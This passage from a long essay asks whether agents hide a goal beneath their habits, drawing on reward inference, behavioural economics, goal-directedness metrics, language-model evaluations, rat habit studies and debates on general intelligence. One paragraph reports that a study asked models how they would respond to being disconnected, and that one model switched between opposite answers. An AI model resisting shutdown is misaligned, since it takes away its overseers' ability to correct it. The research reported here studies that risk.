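To get further, the observer needs beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that can't be learned from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A common one is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it takes each action with probability proportional to e^(β*V*), where *V* is the action's value to the agent and β measures how reliably it chooses well. Assuming that β is positive rules out both the perverse and the indifferent planners.

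This still leaves the possibility that the robot simply likes firing at blue. The observer can exclude it by assuming that rewards depend only on the state of the room afterwards. But a noisily rational robot that wanted less blue would burn the hologram projector more often than not, and this one never does. To explain that, the observer has to add a specific bias, such as "treats holograms as solid objects". With all these assumptions, the observer can conclude that the robot wants less blue, but most of that conclusion comes from the assumptions.

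The assumption that β is positive is especially important because it means that the robot's behaviour responds to a reward, which is very nearly the removal claim itself. It is therefore circular to assume this, fit a reward to the robot's behaviour and conclude that a goal lies beneath the biases.

The theorem limits what an observer can learn from a robot's behaviour, but a robot also has internal workings. Wei Dai's grid robot chose its shots by predicting how many blue cells would remain. In the indifferent pair for this robot, the supposedly indifferent planner would contain Dai's whole program, including the map and the ranking. Relabelling the program doesn't delete the ranking, so an engineer could still edit it and see the behaviour change.

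Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how an agent's internal workings can reveal its goal. Alice is playing poker and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Inspecting Alice's program would show which goal she has if the money-seeking version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50 per cent, while the flattering version estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below 50 per cent. But this works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, and nobody has labelled the variables in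 a brain or a trained network.

### The price of a coffee mug

Economists have had a parallel dispute about people. Standard welfare economics assumes that people have stable preferences and judges policies by how well they satisfy those preferences. Experiments then showed that choices depend on apparently irrelevant circumstances. Many behavioural economists responded by treating the inconsistencies as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what people would have chosen without them, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach models a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The view they criticise is close to the removal claim about robots.

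One of their examples is an experiment that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler published in 1990. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. The experimenters gave other students the mug first and asked whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Both groups faced the same options, since every student would leave with either a mug or some money. The median value placed on the mug was $3.12 among choosers and $7.12 among sellers. The usual explanation is that losing a mug attracts more attention than gaining one.

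The wording of the question seems a poor reason to value a mug more than twice as highly. But even if the gap is a mistake, we can't tell from it whether the sellers' price was too high or the choosers' too low. Both prices might be wrong, or the students might have had no particular price in mind until someone asked. The same problem could arise with a robot that accepts a seven-minute detour to avoid giving up a parcel, but only a three-minute detour to collect an identical one. An engineer can make the two figures match by changing either one, but can't tell from the mismatch which to change.

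A choice between gambles that Infante and colleagues discuss, known as the Allais paradox, shows the same thing algebraically. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. If *u* is the utility of each prize and *u*(0) = 0, the first preference requires

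*u*(500,000) > 0.10 *u*(2,500,000) + 0.89 *u*(500,000),

which simplifies to 0.11 *u*(500,000) > 0.10 *u*(2,500,000). The second preference requires exactly the opposite. Anyone who holds both therefore violates expected utility theory, but can comply with it by giving up either one. The theory has no preference between the two corrections.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy companies sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. An observer can rank the tariffs by price without knowing anything about the customer's mind, but has no such ranking for mugs, or for the choice between an apple and a chocolate bar.

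### Is there an Econ within?

Hausman replied that one can identify a purified preference without supposing an inner agent. In one example, Joe cares about his health and appearance, but he buys cake in a cafeteria that displays it prominently, and he deeply regrets it. Hausman takes Joe's concerns and regrets, which are ordinary facts about him, as enough to show that he would prefer fruit if he weren't making a mistake.

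Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered by describing Joe more fully. He values health, but also small pleasures and some spontaneity. He weighs these in the cafeteria and chooses cake, then weighs them differently in front of the mirror and regrets it. Yet if he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking Joe which moment represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on when he is asked. Anyone who sides with the Joe at the mirror has to assume that the Joe in the cafeteria had the ability to weigh everything correctly but didn't use it. That unused ability is all Infante and colleagues mean by an inner rational agent.

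Hausman also suggested eliciting preferences under unbiased conditions. Infante and colleagues point out that psychologists can find out which of two options people prefer by offering a choice or by asking how much money each is worth to them. Neither method is obviously biased, but they produce different rankings for some pairs. Infante and colleagues add that the best psychological theories of such choices explain them by how people distribute their attention, without needing to label one distribution correct.

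A later defence of purification accepts that people contain no inner rational agent and instead redefines purified preferences. It uses a structural notion of rationality, developed above all by the philosopher John Broome, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together and not how she arrived at them. For example, someone who intends to buy an apple and believes that she has to go to the market for it is irrational if she doesn't intend to go. A person's purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes met all requirements of this kind, and no hidden process has to produce them.

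This definition does answer the objection that purification is bad psychology. But the mug buyer could become consistent at $3.12, $7.12 or anywhere in between, so consistency alone doesn't determine the true price. The definition also doesn't support the removal claim, because it describes what someone would be like after a change, not what is inside them now. In Alexander's example, consistency likewise changed Bob's prison sentences without revealing a correct one.

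### Agents and devices

Another approach is to measure how well any goal explains the behaviour, without trying to identify the exact goal. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compared two kinds of description of a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" description lists a move for each combination of the triangle's last move and what is in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of square, there are 24 combinations and 4²⁴ possible lists, or nearly 300 trillion. In an "agent" description, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional errors.

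If *M*_a and *M*_d are the probabilities that the two kinds of description give to the observed moves, and neither kind is favoured at the start, then by Bayes' rule

P(agent | moves) = *M*_a / (*M*_a + *M*_d).

The device description was more than 200 million times as probable as the agent description for a triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps. The agent description was about 940 times as probable for a triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon, and nearly 100,000 times as probable for one that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The blue balloon was so hard to reach that simple reactions were unlikely to produce even an inefficient route to it.

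The result depends on which descriptions the observer allows. One triangle headed for a balloon, then turned away and went to another. It looked like a device when agents had to keep the same goal, and like an agent when they could change goals. A triangle that moved at random had a 92 per cent probability of being a device, although neither description fitted it well.

The label also doesn't reveal the mechanism. Orseau and colleagues discuss AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level without searching ahead. The network is entirely reactive, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. The triangle had no mechanism for choosing moves, since the experimenters could dictate every step. The measure Orseau and colleagues propose is good for deciding whether Dennett's intentional stance is worth adopting, but a machine that scores highly may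 still contain nothing that represents a goal.

### A score for pursuing an outcome

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also started from Dennett. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the extent to which a supposed goal predicts behaviour better than chance. The prediction assumes that the system achieves the goal to some degree and is otherwise as random as possible. For one decision between *k* actions, this gives

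MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(*a*)] + ln *k*, where π_β(*a*) is proportional to e^(β*U*(*a*)).

Here *U*(*a*) is the value of the outcome of action *a*, and β is the same kind of rationality parameter as before.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. If *U* is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best prediction has β = ln 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. Its MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

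A mouse that avoided the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a minus sign could mark such cases. Without the sign, the measure gives an odd result in the hologram room. Suppose Alexander's robot can shoot either the hologram or the projector, and the supposed goal is to get rid of the blue. The robot always makes the choice that leaves the blue in place, as the perverse planner would, so it gets the maximum score of 0.69.

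The score also depends on which variables the supposed goal concerns. Any system that acts predictably gets the maximum score if its supposed goal is to perform its own actions, as in the pair in which the robot's goal is simply to fire. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise choosing outcomes beyond the actions themselves, and treating a low score only as a lack of evidence for the goals tested. In a small grid world with a cliff, they found that the score fell as the target area grew, even for optimal policies, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the system was pursuing the goal.

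### Language models with blocks and useless keys

Experimenters can remove some of this ambiguity for a language model by stating the goal in the prompt. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tests models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that were available in early 2025, using the score described earlier, which compares what an agent achieves with what its abilities would allow. The models had to stack simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. They could measure a block as often as they liked, with a typical error of 10 per cent. The researchers assessed each model's abilities by testing separately how well it could estimate heights, compare arrangements and carry out a plan. They ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

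Every model took fewer measurements when it had to estimate heights as part of a larger task than when that was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, and three of the readings were higher than any block could be. It generated a note that it should probably measure again, but built its towers without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't close the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks.

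That consistency suggests the score measures a real property of the models, but the score covers only the goal in the prompt. As the researchers themselves point out, a model that has learned in training to finish quickly may be pursuing that aim very efficiently when it measures each block once. This is the old problem that a model which seems to pursue one goal half-heartedly may be fully pursuing two.

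In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a model's bias towards picking up keys it did not need. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, move through grid mazes to a goal square. Rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67 per cent of the time.

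Here "mistake" has a clear meaning, as with the electricity tariffs, because the researchers set the goal and knew that the key was worthless. They could also test the model without the key. In the two-route mazes, it reached the goal in 76 per cent of runs without the key and 71 per cent with it. But removing the key from the maze didn't subtract the bias, because the model's attraction to the key remained. The result shows that the model can navigate when the key is absent, which a large set of navigation rules could also do. Arghal and colleagues conclude that researchers need to examine a model's internal representations as well as test its behaviour.

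### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They used the division of error into squared statistical bias and variance, but instead of retraining a model on new data they gave one trained model the same task again and again. Their measure is the share of the error that varies:

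error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a value of 1 means its errors cancel out on average. Suppose a model writes a program 30 times, and 18 versions pass a certain test. The error is 0.4, of which 0.4² = 0.16 is squared bias and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 is variance. The error-incoherence is 0.24/0.4 = 0.6.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, 5,700 general knowledge questions, 500 software repairs, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On one safety question, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

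The models' errors were more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer. These questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but substantially more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although that trend was noisy.

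The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to reach it reliably.

A survey of eleven people's impressions provided weaker support. Five of them ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and the other six ranked them by how well a single set of goals explained their behaviour. Entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem less coherent to the second.

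Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But on a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, as in the example above, where both are 0.6. If a model improves from 18 passes to 27, its error-incoherence rises to 0.9 just because it fails less often. This effect can't explain the difference between long and short attempts, which had similar accuracy, but it makes comparisons between better and worse models harder to interpret. The researchers also chose tasks with well-defined correct answers, and they warn that consistent error could dominate if developers train models towards a badly specified objective.

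Consistency isn't evidence of a goal either. Alexander's robot makes the same error every time it enters the hologram room, so its error-incoherence there is 0, even though it doesn't represent any outcome. A planner with an unsteady arm could score close to 1 while always aiming at the same target.

An observer can measure variance, or how much a robot's attempts differ from one another, without knowing what the robot was trying to do, but calculating bias requires a target. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group's size and the bias stayed the same. Averaging therefore removes the inconsistent part of the error and leaves the model's typical answer, which may come from a goal or from a fixed rule. A robot can seldom average its actions this way, because it usually can't put the room back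 as it was and try again.

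## Switching off habits in animals, and damage to the human brain

Neuroscientists can test the removal claim on a rat by disabling the part of its brain that sustains a habit and checking whether its behaviour becomes goal-directed. They use the outcome-devaluation test to tell habits from goal-directed actions.

1. Train a hungry rat to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, make the food unattractive. The experimenter can let the rat eat until it is tired of the food, or follow a meal of it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
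3. Return the rat to the lever, but deliver no food.

If food still arrived in step 3, the rat could learn during that step that pressing brings something nasty, and even a pure habit would fade. Without the food, the rat has a reason to press less only if it knows what the lever produces and no longer wants it. A rat that presses as much as before is acting from habit.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two kinds of food, one for pressing a lever and the other for free. They then made some rats averse to the earned food and others averse to the free food. In the test, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the others, so the rats' pressing depended on what it would get them. A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, because the two aversions were about equally strong.

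*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes a finding by Dickinson's group that after long training, however, rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) reports that a loose link between pressing and reward has the same effect even without long training. The link is loose on an interval schedule, where a press delivers food only after a varying length of time has passed. If that time averages ten seconds, a rat gets about six pellets a minute whether it presses once or twice a second. If every tenth press delivered a pellet instead, the rat would get six pellets a minute at the slower rate and twelve at the faster one.

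### Taking the habit away

Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, studied the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain. They used interval schedules to train rats with damage there, and rats that had undergone a sham operation, to press a lever for sugar. They then paired the sugar with nausea for some of the rats. Among these, the sham-operated rats kept pressing in the test, but the rats with damage pressed less. Both groups had cut their consumption of freely available sugar by similar amounts, so the damage hadn't simply made the sugar more repellent. In a second experiment, rats with damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum kept pressing.

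Yin and colleagues suggest that control "reverts" to a goal-directed system when the habit system is disabled. "Reverts" slightly overstates the result, because the damage came before the rats learned to press, so they may never have formed a habit. The experiment shows that a rat without this region can learn the task in a goal-directed way, but not that a rat keeps its goal after forming a habit.

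*Reversible online control of habitual behavior by optogenetic perturbation* (Smith, Virkud and colleagues, 2012) tested established habits in rats. As NIMH's *Switching Off a Specific Brain Region Can Alter Ingrained Habits in Rats* describes, the rats ran a T-shaped maze in which a cue indicated whether to turn towards chocolate milk or sugar water. Training continued long after the rats had mastered the task. The researchers then paired the milk with lithium chloride. The rats stopped drinking the milk but still ran to it when cued.

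The researchers used light to quieten neurons in the infralimbic cortex, a small area at the front of the brain, only during the runs, which took about three seconds each. Runs to the spoiled milk fell by about half, and the rats went to the sugar water instead. The change took three runs on average, or about nine seconds of inhibition, and sometimes appeared during the first run. The rats kept avoiding the milk on later days without the light.

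This is good evidence for the removal claim. When the researchers disabled one part of the brain, the rats' choices began to follow the value of the outcome before the rats had a chance to learn a new rule. Rats with less training had avoided the spoiled reward straight away, so the goal-directed system existed before the habit formed. Unlike Alexander's side module, that system could control the animal's behaviour.

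The infralimbic cortex also matters for the other test of goal-directed action. In *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018) inhibited this area in mice at the moment the mice pressed a lever. Mice that had been pressing out of habit became sensitive again to changes in what pressing achieved.

### What lay beneath the second habit

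Over the following weeks, Smith's rats formed a new habit of running to the sugar water even when the cue pointed to the chocolate milk, and they no longer paused at the junction to look both ways. When the researchers inhibited the infralimbic cortex again, the new habit stopped. Within two runs on average, the rats were obeying the cue and running to the milk, as they had at the start. In MIT's *How the brain controls our habits*, Smith describes the old habit as "lurking there somewhere". The rats drank the milk in the maze, although they still avoided it in their home cages.

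The same intervention in the same animals revealed sensitivity to outcomes the first time and an older habit the second time. Removing a rule therefore lets whatever is next in line control the behaviour, and this may be another rule.

*Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* describes a possible double dissociation, in which habits need the dorsolateral striatum and goal-directed actions need the dorsomedial striatum. Damage to the goal-directed system quickly produces habitual behaviour, and Smith and Graybiel report that researchers have interpreted this as uncovering a habit that was already there. If so, the two systems work side by side and either can take over when the other fails, so habits aren't a layer over a goal-directed core. The experiments tested only levers and mazes, so they don't show that one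 goal-directed system serves many tasks.

Smith and Graybiel doubt that the division is even this neat. They recorded neurons in the dorsolateral striatum while rats learned the maze, and found that activity came to cluster at the start, turn and end of each run. This pattern appeared while the rats were still goal-directed, and stayed nearly the same after their habit broke down. It was stronger on runs when a rat didn't stop to look both ways. Smith and Graybiel conclude that the region helps package a sequence of actions into a unit. In a much older experiment, researchers shortened a familiar maze, and well-trained rats ran straight past the food into the end wall. But a packaged sequence can also serve a goal, just as a robot's planner can use a stored routine for docking.

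### People who did not form habits

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in people by training them for longer.

| People | Task | Amounts of training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one wrist |
| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
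| 43 | Press keys for pictures of coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Some coins began to cost points |
| 64 | Press keys for M&Ms and Fritos | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| 51 | Press keys for M&Ms and popcorn | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

None of the experiments showed that more training made people less sensitive to the change in value. In the shock experiment, responses fell by 74 per cent for the disconnected wrist and by 2 per cent for the other. The two snack experiments closely followed the design of a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, which had been the only published demonstration of the effect in people.

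The training may have been too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. People may also form habits in the laboratory but override them. In one type of experiment, people respond habitually when they have to answer very quickly, but according to their goals when they have longer to prepare. This is the removal claim in reverse, because taking away the time to think uncovers a habit. But *Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports that two standard tests gave different results under time pressure.

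Two other teams also failed to reproduce the 2009 result. Most of their participants kept pressing for the devalued snack after either amount of training, so the teams proposed that one day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that these people still wanted the snack. Someone who is full may press for crisps to eat later, which is acting on a goal, not a habit. They repeated the experiment with 107 people, using money instead of snacks so that earning the devalued outcome meant a loss. The amount of training again made no difference, but most people adjusted their pressing. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about the loss.

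Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, changed what the action achieved instead of how much people wanted the reward. They measured the link between pressing and reward as

ΔP = P(reward given a press) − P(reward given no press).

During training this was 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, so people earned more by pressing. In the test it was 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so they earned more by doing nothing. In the first experiment, 50 people practised one response for 24 two-minute blocks and another for only 6, then reduced both to the same extent. Two further experiments also found no effect of extra practice.

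Some experiments have succeeded in inducing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that a phone game produced stronger habits with longer training, although the most engaged players tended to remain goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* presents a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour, but the experimenters had to exclude 30 to 50 per cent of participants.

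Part of the difficulty is that the devaluation test gives one score for two things. De Wit and colleagues point out that a person who keeps responding may have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. If the stronger system always determines the response, someone with a habit of strength 6 and goal-directed control of strength 5 will keep pressing, and so will someone with strengths of 3 and 2. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding after devaluation. In one study, their errors were related to how well they knew which response produced which outcome, not to how well they knew which response went with which signal. This suggests weak goal-directed control rather than excessive habit.

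Attempts to measure the two systems separately in people have had mixed results. In some studies, people who relied more on a model of the task adjusted better to devaluation, but reliance on simple reinforcement, the supposed basis of habits, was unrelated to how well they adjusted. In the phone game, people who relied more on simple reinforcement tended to be more goal-directed. The case for two separable systems is therefore weaker in people than in rats, where researchers can disable one brain region and observe the effect.

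### Damage to the multiple-demand network

The best human evidence for a general core comes from patients with brain damage. The neuroscientist John Duncan gave the name "multiple-demand network" to a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that are active during many different tasks. These tasks include working memory, holding back a response and switching attention, according to *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*. Duncan proposes that the network assembles what each step of a task requires into a mental program. Patients with major frontal damage sometimes understand a rule but don't follow it, which *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* calls goal neglect.

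Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues found that lesions in this network of frontal and parietal regions were selectively associated with poorer fluid intelligence, the ability to think abstractly and solve unfamiliar problems. According to *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, each further cubic centimetre of damage to the network predicts about the same additional loss, while damage to nearby language regions doesn't predict the loss.

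Such a steady decline fits a process spread across the network, with each region contributing some of the capacity, better than it fits the failure of a single indispensable part. It also fits a large pool of small mechanisms used in different combinations for different problems. A lesion that destroyed a tenth of the pool would then lower performance a little on many problems, even though no mechanism was general.

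In *Cognition disconnected*, Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026) studied scores on 23 tests from 473 patients with damage to particular parts of the brain. They separated a general factor, which reflects what all the tests have in common, from abilities such as language and memory. Lower scores on the general factor were associated mainly with damage to the left hemisphere, and with broken connections between frontal, temporal and parietal regions.

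Two of their patients show why the separation matters. Both did poorly on visuospatial tests, such as copying a figure. One had damage in the right hemisphere and average general ability, so the problem was specifically visuospatial. The other had damage in the left hemisphere and low general ability, but the part of the score specific to visuospatial ability was intact. A robot could likewise drop cups because of a fault in its gripper routine or in something all its routines share, and counting the broken cups wouldn't distinguish the two.

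Researchers disagree about where the general ability is located. Sozer and colleagues link it mainly to the left hemisphere. They used roughly equal numbers of verbal and visual tests, so an excess of language tests probably doesn't explain this result, but they leave the explanation open. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) instead links reasoning to the right frontal lobe. The studies used different tests, so both findings may be correct, but then "reasoning" and "general ability" don't refer to the same component.

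It is also unclear how far a loss of fluid intelligence explains the problems that follow frontal damage. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises studies in which this loss fully explained patients' poor scores on a card-sorting test and some other tasks, but not their difficulties with multitasking. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that frontal patients did worse than healthy people at producing words and on a colour-naming test, even after adjustment for fluid intelligence. According to *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, it is still contentious whether fluid intelligence is one ability or a cluster of abilities.

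Of the four readings of "core", the lesion studies best support a shared process with specialised abilities alongside it. They don't test the removal claim, because the patients lost part of the supposed core, not their habits. We also can't combine these studies with the rat experiments to conclude that the multiple-demand network lies beneath human habits, because it is unclear, according to Smith and Graybiel, which part of the human brain corresponds to the rat's infralimbic cortex.

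### What would have to be true of a robot

Suppose a kitchen robot has spent months putting dirty cups in the dishwasher, and the dishwasher breaks. The rat result applies to this robot only if it has a second controller that can choose what to do with a cup by predicting the outcome. Rats have such a controller before they form the habit. A robot that has only copied people's movements may never have acquired one, in which case disabling its habit would leave it unable to choose what to do with the cup.

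The second controller must also receive the new information about the dishwasher and be able to move the arm. The engineer must be able to disable the habit without damaging the robot's vision or grip. This is easy if the habit is a separate module, but a single trained network may use the same connections for the habit, vision and grip.

The engineer can copy the rat experiments' precautions. The engineer should turn learning off during the test, so that the robot can't form a new rule from its failures, and check that the robot has registered the fault, much as Yin and colleagues checked that their rats had lost interest in the sugar. Disabling another part of similar size would show whether any disruption has the same effect.

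If the robot then washes the cup in the sink, it may have had a goal all along. But if it used the sink every day before the kitchen had a dishwasher, the engineer may have uncovered an older habit, as Smith and colleagues did. To find out, the engineer could turn off the water, tell the robot it is off, and see whether the robot still goes to the sink.

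## Whether ability across tasks is one thing or many

A kitchen robot that copes with a broken dishwasher may also be good at folding shirts and finding its way around an unfamiliar house. It could be using one general ability for all three tasks, or a separate ability for each. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about which is true of people, and AI researchers now have the same argument about machines.

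In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the mind combines specialised modules with a central system that is not modular. He thought perception and language rely on modules, which are fast but can't draw on most of what a person knows. For example, someone who has measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion and found them equal still sees one as longer. He argued that deciding what to believe requires the central system because any fact may be relevant, and an observation about plants can bear on a question in astronomy.

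The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides hold that the whole mind is a bundle of specialised programs that evolved for particular problems. *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015) proposes as a law that any mental program good at one kind of problem will be bad at other kinds. Tooby infers that no master algorithm for general intelligence exists, and that evolution instead combined many "idiot savants", such as those for spatial relations, contagion and emotional expressions. Combining them requires ways to tell which program to trust, translate between their data formats and settle conflicts. Tooby experienced such a conflict when he got stuck halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, where his terror of falling competed with his need to climb to safety.

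Fodor objected in 2000 that whatever assigns problems to the specialised programs has to examine problems of every kind, so it can't be specialised itself. But a bundle of such programs may not need an assigner, since the can-collecting robot Herbert worked without one. Tooby's law is also too strong as he states it, because a preference for simple rules helps with many kinds of problem in a world with patterns.

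Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the equivalent question about AI on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to produce a compact general method of thinking. He thought an AI could use this method to improve itself, so one small project might overtake everyone else. Hanson expected AI to accumulate many specific tools and pieces of knowledge, much as an economy does, with progress spread over many organisations. Large language models don't clearly fit either forecast. The program that trains one is short and works on almost any text, but the network it produces contains billions of numbers, which could encode a general method or an enormous collection of tools.

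### LeCun and Hassabis on chess

In December 2025 the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which people play badly because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves.

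Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he regarded brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it more remarkable that people had invented the game at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

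LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its limited time, memory and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They add that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each.

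Neither side's argument shows much about what is inside the machine. With unlimited memory, a lookup table could also learn any finite task, so Hassabis's criterion doesn't distinguish a reasoner from a collection of rules. On the other side, most of the problems that people can't handle have no pattern, so no learner could master them. The energy argument assumes that learning one task doesn't help with the next, which is the point in dispute.

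LeCun also accepts one kind of core. He describes intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and planning with those predictions, which is the general method described earlier. He denies only that people with this ability are good at everything.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, build on a critique by the philosopher Susan Schneider and deny that general intelligence is a unified capacity. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as having this capacity across a broad range of goals and environments. They argue that there is no correct list of goals and environments and no correct way to weight them, so one formula might give a system an intelligence score of 3.56 while an equally plausible formula gives a very different score.

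They expect AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman at some things and bad at others that people find easy. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may still be very capable, just as people are capable despite being fooled by optical illusions. By the same reasoning, we can infer little about an AI's other abilities from a high score on an IQ test.

The lack of a correct way to weigh different abilities against each other is a good argument against ranking all minds on one scale, but it doesn't rule out a core. There is no correct way to weigh a car's speed against its luggage space either, yet one engine drives the whole car. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's claim that different intellectual skills correlate poorly. That may be true when we compare species, but people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

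### Extracting a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, explains this.

1. Rescale each test so that all of them have the same average and the same spread.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. Find the weighted total of the tests that captures as much of the variation between people as possible.

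This weighted total is the first principal component. (Some methods of factor analysis first set aside the variation that is specific to each test.) If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, all the tests get equal weight, and the component accounts for this share of the variance:

[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*.

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.40, the first principal component accounts for 46 per cent of the variance and the other nine account for 6 per cent each. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent in real tests of people. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, which is this statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would cause the pattern.

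### Thomson's thousand abilities

Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, showed in 1916 that the pattern can arise without any such capacity. Suppose a mind has 1,000 small abilities, and being strong in one has nothing to do with being strong in another. Each test draws on 400 of them at random, and the score is their sum. Two tests then have on average 400 × 400/1,000 = 160 abilities in common. If each ability has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 400 and any two scores have a covariance of 160, so their correlation is

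*r* = 160/400 = 0.40.

In a battery of ten such tests, a general factor accounts for about 46 per cent of the variance, well within the human range, even though the mind in question has no core.
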